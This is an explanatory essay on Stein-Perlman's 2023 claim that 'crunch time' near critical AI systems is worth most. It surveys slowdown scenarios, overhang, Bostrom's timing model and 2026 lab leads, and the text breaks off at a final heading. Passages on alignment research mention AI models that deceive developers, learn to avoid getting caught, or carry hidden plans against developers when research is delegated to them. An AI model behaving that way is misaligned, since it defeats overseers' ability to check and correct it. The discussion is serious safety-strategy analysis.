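# Zach Stein-Perlman's argument that time near the end of AI development is worth most

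## What Stein-Perlman claimed in 2023

Zach Stein-Perlman is an AI safety researcher who wrote a series of online posts in 2023 on slowing AI development. Like many in his field, he feared that a powerful AI system whose aims differ from what its developers intended (a misaligned system) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some comparably permanent loss. People with that fear usually want more time before such systems exist. Stein-Perlman thought a month of that time probably does more good just before the dangerous systems arrive, in the period he and others call crunch time, than several years earlier. If he is right, anyone trying to slow AI should try to make crunch time longer, and a slowdown that delays AI overall but shortens crunch time could do more harm than good.

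He wrote the series while working at AI Impacts, a small research project that Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded in 2014 to answer practical questions about the future of AI. It operates from Berkeley, California, within the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. In October 2023 AI Impacts listed four full-time staff, including Stein-Perlman. Much of his work there was collecting and organising material. In its April to June 2023 newsletter, AI Impacts (2023) credited him with reading lists on AI policy, a compilation of what AI labs had said about public policy, and "an outline of some strategic considerations related to slowing AI progress". The series is based on that outline. It is more a list of considerations than an argument meant to persuade, which partly explains why the claim about late time has so many qualifications.

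### The debate he joined

In *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (5 November 2022), Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez estimated that roughly 80% of alignment researchers were working on technical solutions, and thought the share should be nearer half. They also distinguished two kinds of delay. In one, labs stop because a safety test catches a very advanced system misbehaving shortly before deployment. In the other, the whole field moves more slowly, starting immediately. They argued that a year gained the first way is worth more.

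A reader posting as "Mau" replied that they had not taken their own distinction far enough. Mau wrote that the phrase "buying time" obscured the distinction, even though "end time" seemed "(much) more valuable than earlier time". Mau added that slowing down now might even use up end time, if the careful labs were the ones that slowed and they lost their lead as a result. This comment contains most of Stein-Perlman's argument. He did not present the idea as his own, and he thanked Jimenez for discussion in his post on crunch time.

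Grace (2022), his colleague at AI Impacts, took up slowing in general the following month in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She argued that people who fear a machine will seize control of the world should at least consider not building it, instead of hurrying to build a harmless one first. One objection to slowing that she discussed was the idea of getting close to dangerous AI and then stopping. Stein-Perlman used much the same idea to choose between one slowdown and another.

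In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Stein-Perlman posted the link on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that a pause was not enough and developers should shut everything down. *Slowing Down AI*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, dates his piece there to 8 April. Both proposals called for an immediate halt. Stein-Perlman published his first long post on the subject nine days later. In it he asked, among other things, whether a slowdown does the same good whenever it happens.

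### The posts

Stein-Perlman made the argument across four posts. He published *Slowing AI: Foundations* on LessWrong on 17 April 2023, the same day as a reading list. It went through 22 variables that a slowdown might affect, including which labs it slows most, how governments and researchers come to see AI, and relations between China and the West. The second heading in that post is "Time is more valuable near the end." He expanded on it in *Slowing AI: Crunch time*, a brief post on three questions: what extra time is good for, what is different near the end, and how buying time now trades off with buying it later. Another post, *Cruxes for overhang*, concerns whether progress speeds up again after a temporary slowdown.

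The fourth, *How to think about slowing AI*, came out on 17 September 2023 as part of AI Pause Debate Week, an event on the EA Forum. Here Stein-Perlman cut the 22 variables to four:

- the time until critical systems are in use
- the length of crunch time
- how safe the labs are that build those systems
- how readily labs coordinate instead of racing

He then used them to judge seven scenarios as good, great or bad. The scenarios ranged from one careful lab slowing down on its own to a strong global treaty.

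In his introduction to the series, *Slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman ranked the posts, called the last three "bad", and recommended the September post as the best short starting point. He also wrote that "Slowing AI" is often a poor name for the real goal, which combines slowing with extending crunch time, concentrating on the risky kinds of AI, and various side aims. The claim about late time is therefore one of the main tests readers are meant to use to tell a good slowdown from a bad one.

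### The terms

Stein-Perlman measures everything in his argument from the arrival of a critical system. In September he defined this as a system whose deployment would cause an existential catastrophe if it were misaligned, or which could perform a "pivotal act" if it were aligned, meaning an act that decisively helps prevent such a catastrophe. He found the concept useful but called it a simplification, because the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe are not identical to those needed to prevent one, both depend on the state of the world as well as on the system, and deployment comes in degrees.

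The remaining terms describe the position of the companies that might build a critical system. Suppose a lab has trained one but does not yet trust it. The alignment tax is the extra time, money or loss of performance needed to make the system safe. Whether the lab can accept this depends partly on its lead time, which is how far ahead of its rivals it is. If the safety work takes six months, a lab with a nine-month lead can do it and stay in front, but a lab with a two-month lead cannot. A lab that slows down while others catch up "burns" its lead, which it can do only once.

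In these posts, the field's multipolarity is high when many labs are near the frontier and the gaps between them are small. (A "multipolar scenario" is different. It refers to a world with several powerful AI systems or AI-equipped actors.) Overhang is the extent to which labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more computing power in training. Stein-Perlman noted that people had no agreed definition of the word, and in another 2023 post he proposed that they avoid the phrase "compute overhang". Overhang matters here because a limit on training can leave labs able to improve their systems suddenly when the limit ends.

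### The claim and its hedges

Stein-Perlman stated the claim most fully in *Slowing AI: Crunch time*. He noted that it is "often asserted" and agreed that "roughly, crunch time is more valuable and higher leverage than the time before it". He qualified this by writing that the answer depends on which goal one has in mind, and that even for a single goal the size of the difference is unclear.

"More valuable" and "higher leverage" are separate claims. Crunch time is more valuable if an extra month of it does more good than an extra month earlier, and higher leverage if a given piece of work or conversation with a minister achieves more during that period. Someone could accept the second claim and doubt the first if, for instance, they thought the few decisive actions of crunch time would take a week however long the period lasted.

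How much late time is worth also depends on what it is used for. Stein-Perlman's list of uses for extra time includes technical safety research, strategy and governance research, government action, paying the alignment tax, and field-building. A lab can pay the tax on a critical system only once it has that system, so for this purpose only late time counts. For field-building, an early year may be worth as much as a late one or more, because a researcher who enters the field five years before the end has five years to become good at the work. Stein-Perlman called government action "not obviously good", though he expected it to help on balance.

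He also wrote that many of the differences between crunch time and earlier time depend on whether the people involved realise that the end of AI development is near. If they do not, the period may go by like any other.

In April, Stein-Perlman wrote that the size of the benefits was uncertain and could change the conclusions. He was firmer in *How to think about slowing AI*, where he wrote that more time before critical systems is good and more time close to them is "especially good". He tied the benefit most directly to alignment research and to labs paying the alignment tax. He was less sure about demonstrating risks and governance, which he qualified with "potentially". He explicitly assumed that AI safety is hard enough for small changes in his four variables to matter a great deal. He also assumed that powerful AI will come eventually and that the main task is to align it, which let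 him ignore dangers that might arise during a delay. In April he had counted those dangers, both misuse of AI and risks from other sources, against delay.

Stein-Perlman did not say how many times more valuable crunch time is than ordinary time, not even as a range, and the practical advice depends on that number. Suppose critical systems are due in ten years, and the last of those years is crunch time. A pause now would push them back to eleven years, but progress afterwards would be faster and crunch time would shrink to six months. The world would gain a year and a half of ordinary time and lose half a year of crunch time. If a month of crunch time is worth twice an ordinary month, the pause is still worthwhile. At three times it breaks even, and at ten times it is a serious mistake. "Roughly more valuable" is enough to rank two plans that delay AI equally and differ only in how much crunch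 time they leave, but not to choose between a plan that gives more total time and one that gives more crunch time. The pause that the open letter asked for may well have presented that choice.

### Four meanings of crunch time

Stein-Perlman's account of which time was worth more also changed from post to post. In April he called the phrase ambiguous and said that he "vaguely" meant periods with three properties. The first was strategic clarity, meaning that people know enough about what dangerous AI will look like, and who will build it, to tell which actions help. The second was open windows of opportunity, when governments or companies will take steps they would refuse at other times. The third was the existence of powerful models. Later in the post, the third property became "almost-dangerous models", which is much narrower. He referred readers to "Rough notes on 'crunch time'" by the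 researcher Michael Aird for the concept. The notes were unpublished, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the definition was Aird's.

In the post devoted to crunch time, the phrase means the time "shortly before critical models are deployed". The three properties now appear in a list of things that are different later, and one of them, that new windows of opportunity will open, is qualified with a "maybe". An open window had been part of what crunch time meant in April, but here it is a prediction about crunch time that could turn out to be wrong.

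The September post defines crunch time by nearness alone, with a footnote saying that "near" is a matter of degree. When a commenter asserted that crunch time had already begun, a reply, apparently from Stein-Perlman, said that the phrase "has many meanings" but in this post mostly meant a time shortly before critical systems "in which alignment research is much more productive". This fourth definition is demanding, and it assumes part of the conclusion, since a period defined by productive research is bound to be a good one for research. It leaves open whether any such period will come, and others in the same discussion doubted that it would.

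These differences matter because clarity, open windows and powerful models may not arrive together. Governments may be ready to act years before anyone has built a nearly dangerous system, and may have lost interest by the time someone does. A lab may have such a system without officials or the public knowing, so that the end of AI development is near but no window is open. Clarity may also never come, since Stein-Perlman himself expected that the world near the end might look "much crazier" and change faster.

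The choice of definition also changes what it takes to extend crunch time. Under the April version, if the other two properties are in place, a frightening demonstration that gets governments' attention lengthens crunch time by starting it sooner, even if no lab slows down. Under the September version, the same demonstration can at most make crunch time more useful, and only slowing the final stage of development lengthens it. Nearness is the better definition for testing the claim because the benefits are not part of the definition, but nobody can measure how near a deployment is before it happens.

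## Why time near the end would be worth more

If crunch time means only the last stretch before deployment, its extra value has to come from something that happens then. Stein-Perlman's lists contain four possible sources of that value. Researchers have stronger models to work with, people know better what the dangerous systems will look like, governments and labs may be more ready to act, and a lab can work on making the critical system itself safe because that system now exists. These depend on different conditions, so a late month could be worth far more than an early one for some purposes and no more for others.

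### Stronger models to study

In *Slowing AI: Crunch time*, Stein-Perlman wrote only one line about models, saying that they will be more powerful near the end, "boosting technical AI safety research". He could mean that researchers will have better models to study, or that the models will do some of the research. The first is more likely, because he had written in April that governance work near the end gains mostly from strategic clarity "rather than the existence of powerful models", which suggests that technical work gains from having powerful models to study.

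To learn how to stop a model from deceiving its developers, researchers need a model that can deceive. With a weaker one, they can theorise or build a toy version, but they cannot test whether a remedy stops the deception. Extra time with a strong model gives them more rounds of testing and improving remedies. This helps only if the dangerous behaviour appears in some model before the critical one is in use, and if the remedies also work on the critical model.

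Nora Belrose used much the same premise to argue against a pause in the September 2023 debate. Belrose wrote that alignment research depends on tight feedback loops, and that a pause would force researchers to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. As evidence, Belrose cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. Belrose thought the theory they produced in those years was at best of little use, and that some of it was misleading.

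Stein-Perlman and Belrose therefore agree that a halt in 2023 would have been a poor time for research. But Belrose's argument also counts against a late halt, since researchers would be limited to the last models built before it. How much that matters depends on how long researchers can keep learning new things from a model of fixed strength. Stein-Perlman's argument requires that they can do so for a long time, at least with models close to the critical ones. The years before 2020 provide little evidence about this, because models then were so far from dangerous.

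A commenter on the April post objected that slowing AI "is useless if it slows alignment by the same amount", but added that this was not quite right, because a slowdown would still give people time to make sense of AI, govern it and pay the alignment tax. The objection is sound when applied to studying models. If a slowdown delays both the critical system and the models researchers need by two years, researchers get no extra time to study those models before the critical system arrives. They benefit only if they have a strong model for longer before that point, so the objection is a reason to prefer time near the end.

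Greg Colbourn, commenting on the September post, did not expect alignment research to become much more productive near the end, or at least not enough to reduce the relative risk. He thought researchers already had more models than they could study, and he wanted no stronger systems until they could explain the inner workings of the existing ones. He pointed out that the best such work in 2023 was on models no larger than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

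Seeing a failure also doesn't guarantee that developers can fix it. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, warned that someone with a nearly finished system that reliably deceives people may still not know how to stop the deception, and may think they have succeeded when they have only made the system better at not getting caught.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives another reason for caution. Its author is "quite positive" about how well aligned current models are, but very worried about later ones. Alignment is fairly easy if developers only need to train away faults they can easily detect, such as models cheating to earn reward in training. If it requires more, the failures that matter most may first appear in later models. Time with those models would then be more valuable, provided researchers can detect the failures.

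### Models that do the research

On the other reading, models near the end do some of the research themselves. A commenter on Byrnes's essay thought language models would probably speed up research before human-level AI arrives, and imagined an extreme case in which the final year contains more scientific work than all of previous human history.

A late month would then come with much more machine labour than an early one. But labs can also use that labour to make models more capable, which makes the critical system arrive sooner.

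The same commenter gave some rough numbers. If automated research had begun immediately, in early 2023, three labs would have had the best models. One of them, Anthropic, focused largely on safety, so perhaps a third of the automated research would have gone to safety. If it began two years later, after five companies that cared less about safety had joined the field, the share might be an eighth. The commenter saw this as a possible reason to want the final period to start sooner. By the same reasoning, a crowded field, which Stein-Perlman expected near the end, could cancel much of the benefit of better tools.

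Another commenter on the September post thought that researchers might well learn more about models' motivations from newer kinds of system, but found it "outlandish" to expect new systems to help with the harder parts of alignment. That work is difficult to delegate because some assistants may be incompetent or ill-intentioned. The person in charge has to know enough to tell whose work is good, and nobody knows enough to do that for the hardest parts of alignment.

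*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* makes the same case at more length, arguing that a client who knows nothing about a field is at least as likely to hire someone equally ignorant, or someone happy to hide the problems, as a real expert. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) analyzes delegation formally. It builds on a result that, under standard conditions, a rational agent will hand her decisions to an expert if and only if she would adopt the expert's probabilities as her own on learning them. The paper concludes that broad delegation is hard to justify even when both sides are rational and well understood, and would probably be harder to justify with an AI whose goals are opaque.

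The replies are mostly attempts to narrow the problem. Carlsmith (2025) points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people can evaluate research directly or evaluate the process that produced it, and usually do both. He is somewhat reassured that other sciences, and research on making AI more capable, face similar problems. The objection is also weaker where experiments or formal proofs can settle whether the work is right.

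*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* proposes training AI agents to improve their beliefs as well as the best humans can, and to report their findings as faithfully as top experts do. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends handing over safety work to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires. These AIs would need to have no hidden plans against their developers, and to be wise in areas where feedback is poor or absent. The last condition more or less restates the commenter's objection, because people are least able to check for wisdom in those areas. AI labour is therefore a good reason to value late time for experimental work, but a much weaker reason to value it for the conceptual work that the pessimists worry about most.

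### Research that cannot wait

More researchers, human or artificial, can speed up work that divides into parts, but they help less with serial work, where each step depends on the one before. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that alignment needs a good deal of both. He expected only "a handful of years if we're lucky" for serial work once there is a rudimentary artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities across most fields. If the field has to rethink its basic ideas three times before it can see the solution, he doubted that it could do so in five years, however large it had grown. Even the 25 years in his illustration seemed fast to him. He had tried and failed to shorten the serial work by getting several people who could each lead research to work in the same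 direction.

One response to Soares was that little alignment work has to be done in sequence. On this view, much conceptual work is confused, and researchers can't tell progress from plausible error until there are real systems that plan and pursue goals.

Byrnes accepted that some safety work has to wait, such as checking an AGI's source code for bugs, but he disagreed that researchers should therefore save their effort for the end. Hiring ten times as many people does not make a project go ten times faster. Concepts can take years to develop and years more to win acceptance, tools need building and debugging, and recruits need training. Meanwhile, someone less careful may be about to deploy. If the solution turns out to be a completely different approach to AGI, there will be no time to start again, whereas the same finding years earlier could have steered the field.

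These are good arguments against postponing work, but they do not show that late time is worth less. If the last year is very short of time, another six months of it could be very valuable. The arguments do undermine the idea that late time is always worth more than early time. A line of research that needs 25 years of sequential thinking benefits as much from an extra month in its third year as in its twenty-fourth, and an early result has longer to influence which systems people build. For this kind of work, a slowdown that adds a year and a half of ordinary time but removes six months of crunch time is a clear gain.

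People disagree about how much safety research is like this. Another reader of Byrnes's essay, who agreed with him, conceded that alignment research would at some point have stopped making progress if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for fifty years, but thought the field was still very far from that point in early 2023. If so, researchers still had plenty to do without stronger models.

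### Clearer targets and willing governments

Stein-Perlman expected people near the end to know more about what critical systems would look like. Technical researchers could then drop methods meant for kinds of AI that nobody will build, and officials could write rules for the right systems and companies. He noted that safety research is useful more or less directly, but governance research helps only once somebody acts on it. A lab can try a new safety method within days, while even a well-targeted law may take longer to pass than crunch time lasts.

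The value of clarity for governance therefore depends on whether governments and labs are willing to act. Stein-Perlman thought they would be more aware of AI and its risks near the end, and that new windows of opportunity might open. In the 2022 discussion of buying time, one comment predicted that slowing down would be much easier later, because clear demonstrations of danger would win over people who did not yet see a need for it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. It also notes that advanced AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to control.

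Yet the same developments could make slowing harder. In April, Stein-Perlman wrote that by then AI will be worth more money, the industry will have more momentum, and there may be more labs near the frontier. He also expected the field to be more crowded, with people outside AI safety having more of the influence. He thought the world might be stranger and change faster, so that earlier plans no longer fit.

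A government that is willing to act may still act badly. Stein-Perlman worried that advocates might persuade officials that AI is powerful without persuading them that it is dangerous, which would give governments a reason to race to build it. He thought government action was good on balance, but this is one way it could do more harm than good.

Crowding also affects the two halves of his claim differently. If hundreds of organisations are lobbying a minister, one more safety researcher has less leverage than before. But an extra month may still be very valuable, because the minister and everyone else can use it.

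### Making the critical system safe

The alignment tax is the most direct reason to want more time near the end. Suppose a lab has trained a critical system that needs six months of safety work but will be deployed in four. Two more months at this point could prevent a catastrophe, while two more months five years earlier would not have helped. The extra time also has to come before release because, as Stein-Perlman noted in April, deployed systems are hard to withdraw and become more capable as people find new ways to use them.

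The lab must recognise what it has, be willing to hold it back, and have enough of a lead that no rival deploys first. It also needs a remedy it can apply in the time available. If the work takes six months, a fifth month of delay may achieve very little without the sixth, and a seventh adds little more. If making the system safe means starting again with a different design, no plausible amount of crunch time is enough. So late time can be very valuable for making the system safe, but only if the tax is moderate.

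### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) built a model in which the pace of safety progress changes when the real system becomes available. He considered only the interests of people alive today. Waiting has a downside for them, because some will die before a successful superintelligence could extend their lives. In his basic case, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it.

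On his basic figures, a person with 40 years left on average has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year. If the risk of catastrophe at launch is currently 20% and the future is not discounted, another year of waiting is worthwhile only if safety work lowers that risk by about two percentage points. Waiting is clearly worthwhile when research is halving the risk every few months, but not when it removes half a point a year. The best launch date therefore depends heavily on the pace of safety work at each stage.

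Bostrom divided the process into periods before and after AGI is technically ready to deploy:

| Period | Length | Pace of safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, before AGI is ready | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | Moderate |
| Phase 2a | Weeks to months | Very rapid |
| Phase 2b | About a year | Fast |
| Phase 2c | Several years | Similar to Phase 1 |
| Phase 2d | Indefinite | Very slow |

In Phase 1, before AGI is ready, researchers can work only on theory and on earlier systems. In Phase 2, once it is ready, they can probe the actual system under controlled conditions and may be able to use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall". Progress then slows as they run out of easier problems. For a wide range of starting risks, Bostrom finds that the best plan is to pause briefly at the beginning of Phase 2, often for months or a few years. He also expects small changes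 in the length of this pause to matter more than equally small changes in the length of Phase 1, which is very close to Stein-Perlman's claim.

In another version, nobody knows the system's starting risk, which could be anything from 1% to 99%. Developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by a further fifth, and a system with an 80% risk fails the test 80% of the time. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

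The windfall is an assumption of the model, so the results are not evidence that it exists. If Colbourn is right and research hardly speeds up, there is no special reason to pause at that moment. And if the hardest problems need decades of sequential thought, a brief pause will not solve them, even if the easier ones are solved quickly.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it is best to hurry through Phase 1 and reach the productive period sooner. But Stein-Perlman thought that speeding up now was generally harmful, because it shortens the time available without adding any near the end. Byrnes had already compared bringing the final period forward to putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for some years. The disagreement is largely about whose interests count. Bostrom's argument for hurrying is that people now living would die during a delay, but he notes that even very long delays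 can be best for someone who also gives weight to future generations.

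## How slowing early can cost time later

Even if a month of crunch time is worth ten ordinary months, an early slowdown that left crunch time alone would still help, though less than a late slowdown of the same length. Stein-Perlman's case against some early slowdowns therefore needs a second premise, that they shorten crunch time. He described two ways this could happen. The leading labs might use up their lead and be unable to slow down during crunch time. Or progress might speed up once the slowdown ends, so that critical systems arrive later but crunch time is shorter.

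### Burning a lead

Any lead a lab loses today will be unavailable later, when it has a critical system to make safe. How much of that lead a slowdown uses up depends on which labs it slows. In *Slowing AI: Crunch time*, Stein-Perlman gave the example of a temporary ban on training runs that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-4 took about twice that many. The ban would stop the leading labs while the others caught up to the limit. Making computing power more expensive would slow all labs about equally, and reducing the spread of ideas would mostly slow the labs that are behind.

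He also noted in *How to think about slowing AI* that progress at one lab tends to help the others, because labs publish research, release models, and leak some of what they know. A leader that pauses for six months therefore gives its followers less to copy, and may lose less than six months of its lead.

### Catching up after a pause

In *Cruxes for overhang*, on the AI Impacts blog, Stein-Perlman compared two simple models of what happens when a lab pauses bigger training runs and then resumes them. In the first, the lab catches up to where it would have been without the pause. In the second, it resumes at its old rate, so a six-month pause leaves it permanently six months behind. He wrote that the truth was "somewhere in the middle", but that he did not know where.

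The answer also determines whether a lab that pauses alone burns its lead. If it catches up fully, it gets its lead back, but its systems improve very quickly along the way. If it resumes at the old rate, there is no burst of progress, but it has lost the lead. Suppose a lab with a nine-month lead pauses for six months and later recovers two of them. It ends up with a five-month lead, having made two months' worth of progress in a rush. The four months of lost lead and the two months of rushed progress add up to the length of the pause. So anyone who warns that one lab's pause would cost it the full six months of lead and also create six months of overhang is counting the same months twice. (Even with full catch-up, a rival could deploy a critical system first if the pause lasted longer than the lead.)

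A government limit on everyone's training runs can leave less time later, because followers catch up while the limit holds and all developers can scale up quickly when it ends.

Stein-Perlman illustrated the second effect with a lab that would normally increase its training compute tenfold every year, under a policy that allows only a doubling. After two years the lab is using 4 times as much compute as at the start instead of 100 times as much, a 25-fold gap. If the policy then ends and the lab can increase its compute 100-fold a year, it closes the gap in about 17 months. While it is catching up, each tenfold increase takes six months instead of twelve. If crunch time falls in that period and depends mainly on compute, it is half as long.

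This happens only if labs can scale up that fast and the limit stops binding them, either because the government lifts it or because labs break it or move abroad. Chips, at least, are likely to be available if a policy restricts training but lets companies keep building data centres. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. Labs would buy much of that capacity to run their existing models, and could switch some of it to training.

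Stein-Perlman did not expect complete catch-up even then. Labs learn from each training run, so a very large run goes better if the lab did one a tenth the size the year before. Better models also lead to further progress by speeding up research, bringing in revenue and investment, attracting talented researchers, and producing useful data through their users. A lab held back for two years misses much of this. The normal tenfold growth in his example includes these effects, so the lab would not want to scale all the way up to 100 times its starting compute.

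He thought a sudden end to a limit was plausible but far from inevitable. The law might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government frightened by a foreign rival's success might repeal it after a "Sputnik moment". He advised planning the ending in advance, ideally by raising the limit gradually or replacing it with safety tests of large training runs. He also called the general claim that slowing AI creates overhang "far too strong", because it does not apply to measures such as making compute more expensive.

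A policy that slows AI development early is worthwhile only if the time it adds is worth more than the time it removes later. If it adds 12 early months and removes 3 late ones, for example, a late month must be worth less than 4 early ones. That could be true for slow conceptual research but false for making a finished critical system safe.

### Looking for overhang in other technologies

Stein-Perlman doubted that good historical comparisons existed. A colleague at AI Impacts later searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped a technology and growth then returned to the old trend.

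The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engines had kept improving during the pause, and once a jet-powered car broke the record, speeds rose very fast for two years, but they did not quite reach the earlier trend before progress stopped again. Progress in optical cables also paused and then fully recovered, but that pause was caused by a technical problem that took three simultaneous changes to solve. There was no good cost data for alcohol after Prohibition, and Americans drank less after the ban than before it.

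The colleague concluded that growth after a pause in AI would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974 American biologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later. A ban also drives away investors and talented people and reduces demand for the inputs that would have to keep improving. Demand would fall less under a limit on training alone, because companies would still want chips to run their models.

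Several readers disagreed. One cited the naval treaties between the world wars, which restricted warship building while aircraft kept improving. By this reader's count, American aircraft carrier strength then grew about eightfold in four years of war. The colleague looked into the example and found the tonnage data too unreliable to use, and another commenter pointed out that the country was building carriers because it was at war. A second reader thought nuclear power had a large stock of unused reactor designs and would grow slowly at first and then quickly if safety rules were relaxed. A third saw overhang in the history of machine learning, where better hardware had often let researchers beat records just by trying methods that older machines could not run.

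I expect the search to find little, whether or not AI is prone to overhang, because governments have seldom stopped an important technology and then allowed it again. The naval example also suggests that catch-up would be worst if fear of a rival ended the pause, because governments and labs would then be likely to catch up as fast as they could.

### Seven verdicts

In September 2023, Stein-Perlman applied these ideas to seven scenarios.

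| Scenario | Verdict | His main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous AI slows uniformly, as if by magic | Great | Delays critical systems and lengthens crunch time, with almost no downside |
| One leading, safety-conscious lab slows now | Bad | Delays AI slightly; the lab becomes irrelevant, and less careful labs build the critical systems |
| All leading labs slow together during crunch time | Great | Delays critical systems and lengthens crunch time |
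| All leading labs slow together now | Bad | Burns their lead, so slowing again later would put them behind |
| Strong global treaty | Great | Stops unsafe development everywhere; it might collapse, leaving faster progress spread over more labs and countries |
| Strong US regulation | Good | Stops unsafe development in the US; probably harmful overall if labs elsewhere take the lead |
| US moratorium now | Bad | If short, faster progress follows and more, less careful labs join the frontier; if long, foreign labs eventually overtake |

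These verdicts are hard to reconcile with *Slowing AI: Crunch time*, in which Stein-Perlman asked how buying time now trades off with buying time later and answered, "Largely it doesn't." He reasoned that a policy regime that slows dangerous AI would mostly make similar regimes more likely in future, but he treated labs using up their lead as an exception. By September, lost lead time was his main objection to two of the seven scenarios and part of his objection to a third.

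One way to reconcile the posts is to ask whether a restraint will still apply to the labs at the frontier in crunch time, whoever imposed it. This works better than distinguishing lasting rules from voluntary slowdowns. That distinction fits most of the table, since rules can still bind every lab in crunch time, while a lab that has volunteered once may be too far behind to do so again. But it does not fit the moratorium, a government policy that Stein-Perlman still called bad. A short moratorium would end before crunch time, and a long one would let foreign labs overtake. He raised the same danger about strong US regulation but called that good, and his footnotes suggest why. By regulation he meant mainly oversight of large training runs through a ceiling on compute, safety tests that stop a run only until the lab can make the model safe, or both. American labs could keep working under tests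 of that kind.

The September post also mentions that coordination "may facilitate more coordination later". If so, labs that slowed together in 2023 would have gained experience, and perhaps trust, that could help them do it again. Stein-Perlman's verdict on that scenario conflicts with this point because it includes the lost lead but not this benefit.

David Manheim, who had commented on a draft, objected that the scenarios described end states without saying who does what or how negotiations proceed. He argued that in real politics, how people pursue a goal determines where they end up. Stein-Perlman agreed that thinking about end states was not enough, but called it a necessary first step that exposes real disagreements.

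Greg Colbourn used the same point to defend a US moratorium. He argued that countries could build an international treaty on that precedent, and that the US was probably at least one or two years ahead of the rest of the world. Stein-Perlman accepted that American policy can lead to international law and should count for something. If a moratorium makes a global treaty much more likely, then one of his "bad" scenarios can lead to one of his "great" ones, and scoring them separately in a table undervalues the moratorium. The effect could also go the other way. In April, Stein-Perlman had speculated that slowing the West early might make it more worried about China later.

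In another exchange that year, he wrote that a slowdown would probably do more harm than good if it was not global, ended too early or was easy to evade. When the other person complained that he seemed to want "an immediately perfect strategy", he replied that he would welcome early successes that led towards lasting rules, such as global monitoring of computing power, but feared that most pauses would not lead there. The disagreement is largely about a political forecast, for which he offered little evidence.

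### The American lead in 2026

The verdicts also depend on the leading labs being good ones to have ahead. In 2023 Stein-Perlman thought it lucky that the leaders (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and maybe Anthropic) were safety-conscious and concentrated in America. He added that this mattered only if their leads lasted and dangerous AI was close enough that the same labs would still be ahead in crunch time.

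The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, gives a rough check. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table converts gaps in score into months at that rate.

| Lab | Best model by mid-August 2026 | Score | Approximate months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | Less than 1 |
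| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

The margins of error are several points wide, so the order of neighbouring labs means little. The scores also cover only released models, and a lab may have a stronger one it hasn't released. The labs are even closer in the Arena ranking, where people vote between two models' answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of one another in that ranking in March. With a 25-point gap, people prefer the higher-ranked model only about 53% of the time.

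Stein-Perlman's premise has partly held up. Two of the three labs he named were still leading, and both are American, though the index does not measure how careful they are. But leads have become much shorter. In September 2023, GPT-4 was about five points ahead of the best model from any other lab, or about ten months ahead at the pace of progress then. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 stayed on top for roughly a year, and that the longest lead since, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

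The case for saving a lead is weaker if competitors will soon close it anyway. OpenAI's 2023 lead disappeared within months even though the company took no long pause, so pausing that year would have used up time it was about to lose. American labs' lead over Chinese ones has lasted better. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. Colbourn's estimate of at least one or two years was therefore too high for most of that period.

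Estimates for 2026 are mostly shorter. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla gives the same figure for the gap between Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier. The gap may have widened again in the autumn, since Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, above the earlier trend. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newest model took 93 days to match an earlier American one, but is 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on another index.

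Chinese labs might also need longer than these figures indicate to overtake American labs that had paused. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the US since 2022 and about 10% to China. Chinese labs would also have fewer new American models to learn from. Still, if making a critical system safe took six months, the American labs might just have enough time if they slowed together. On the August figures, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could slow for that long alone without losing first place.

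## Recognising the critical period and slowing in it

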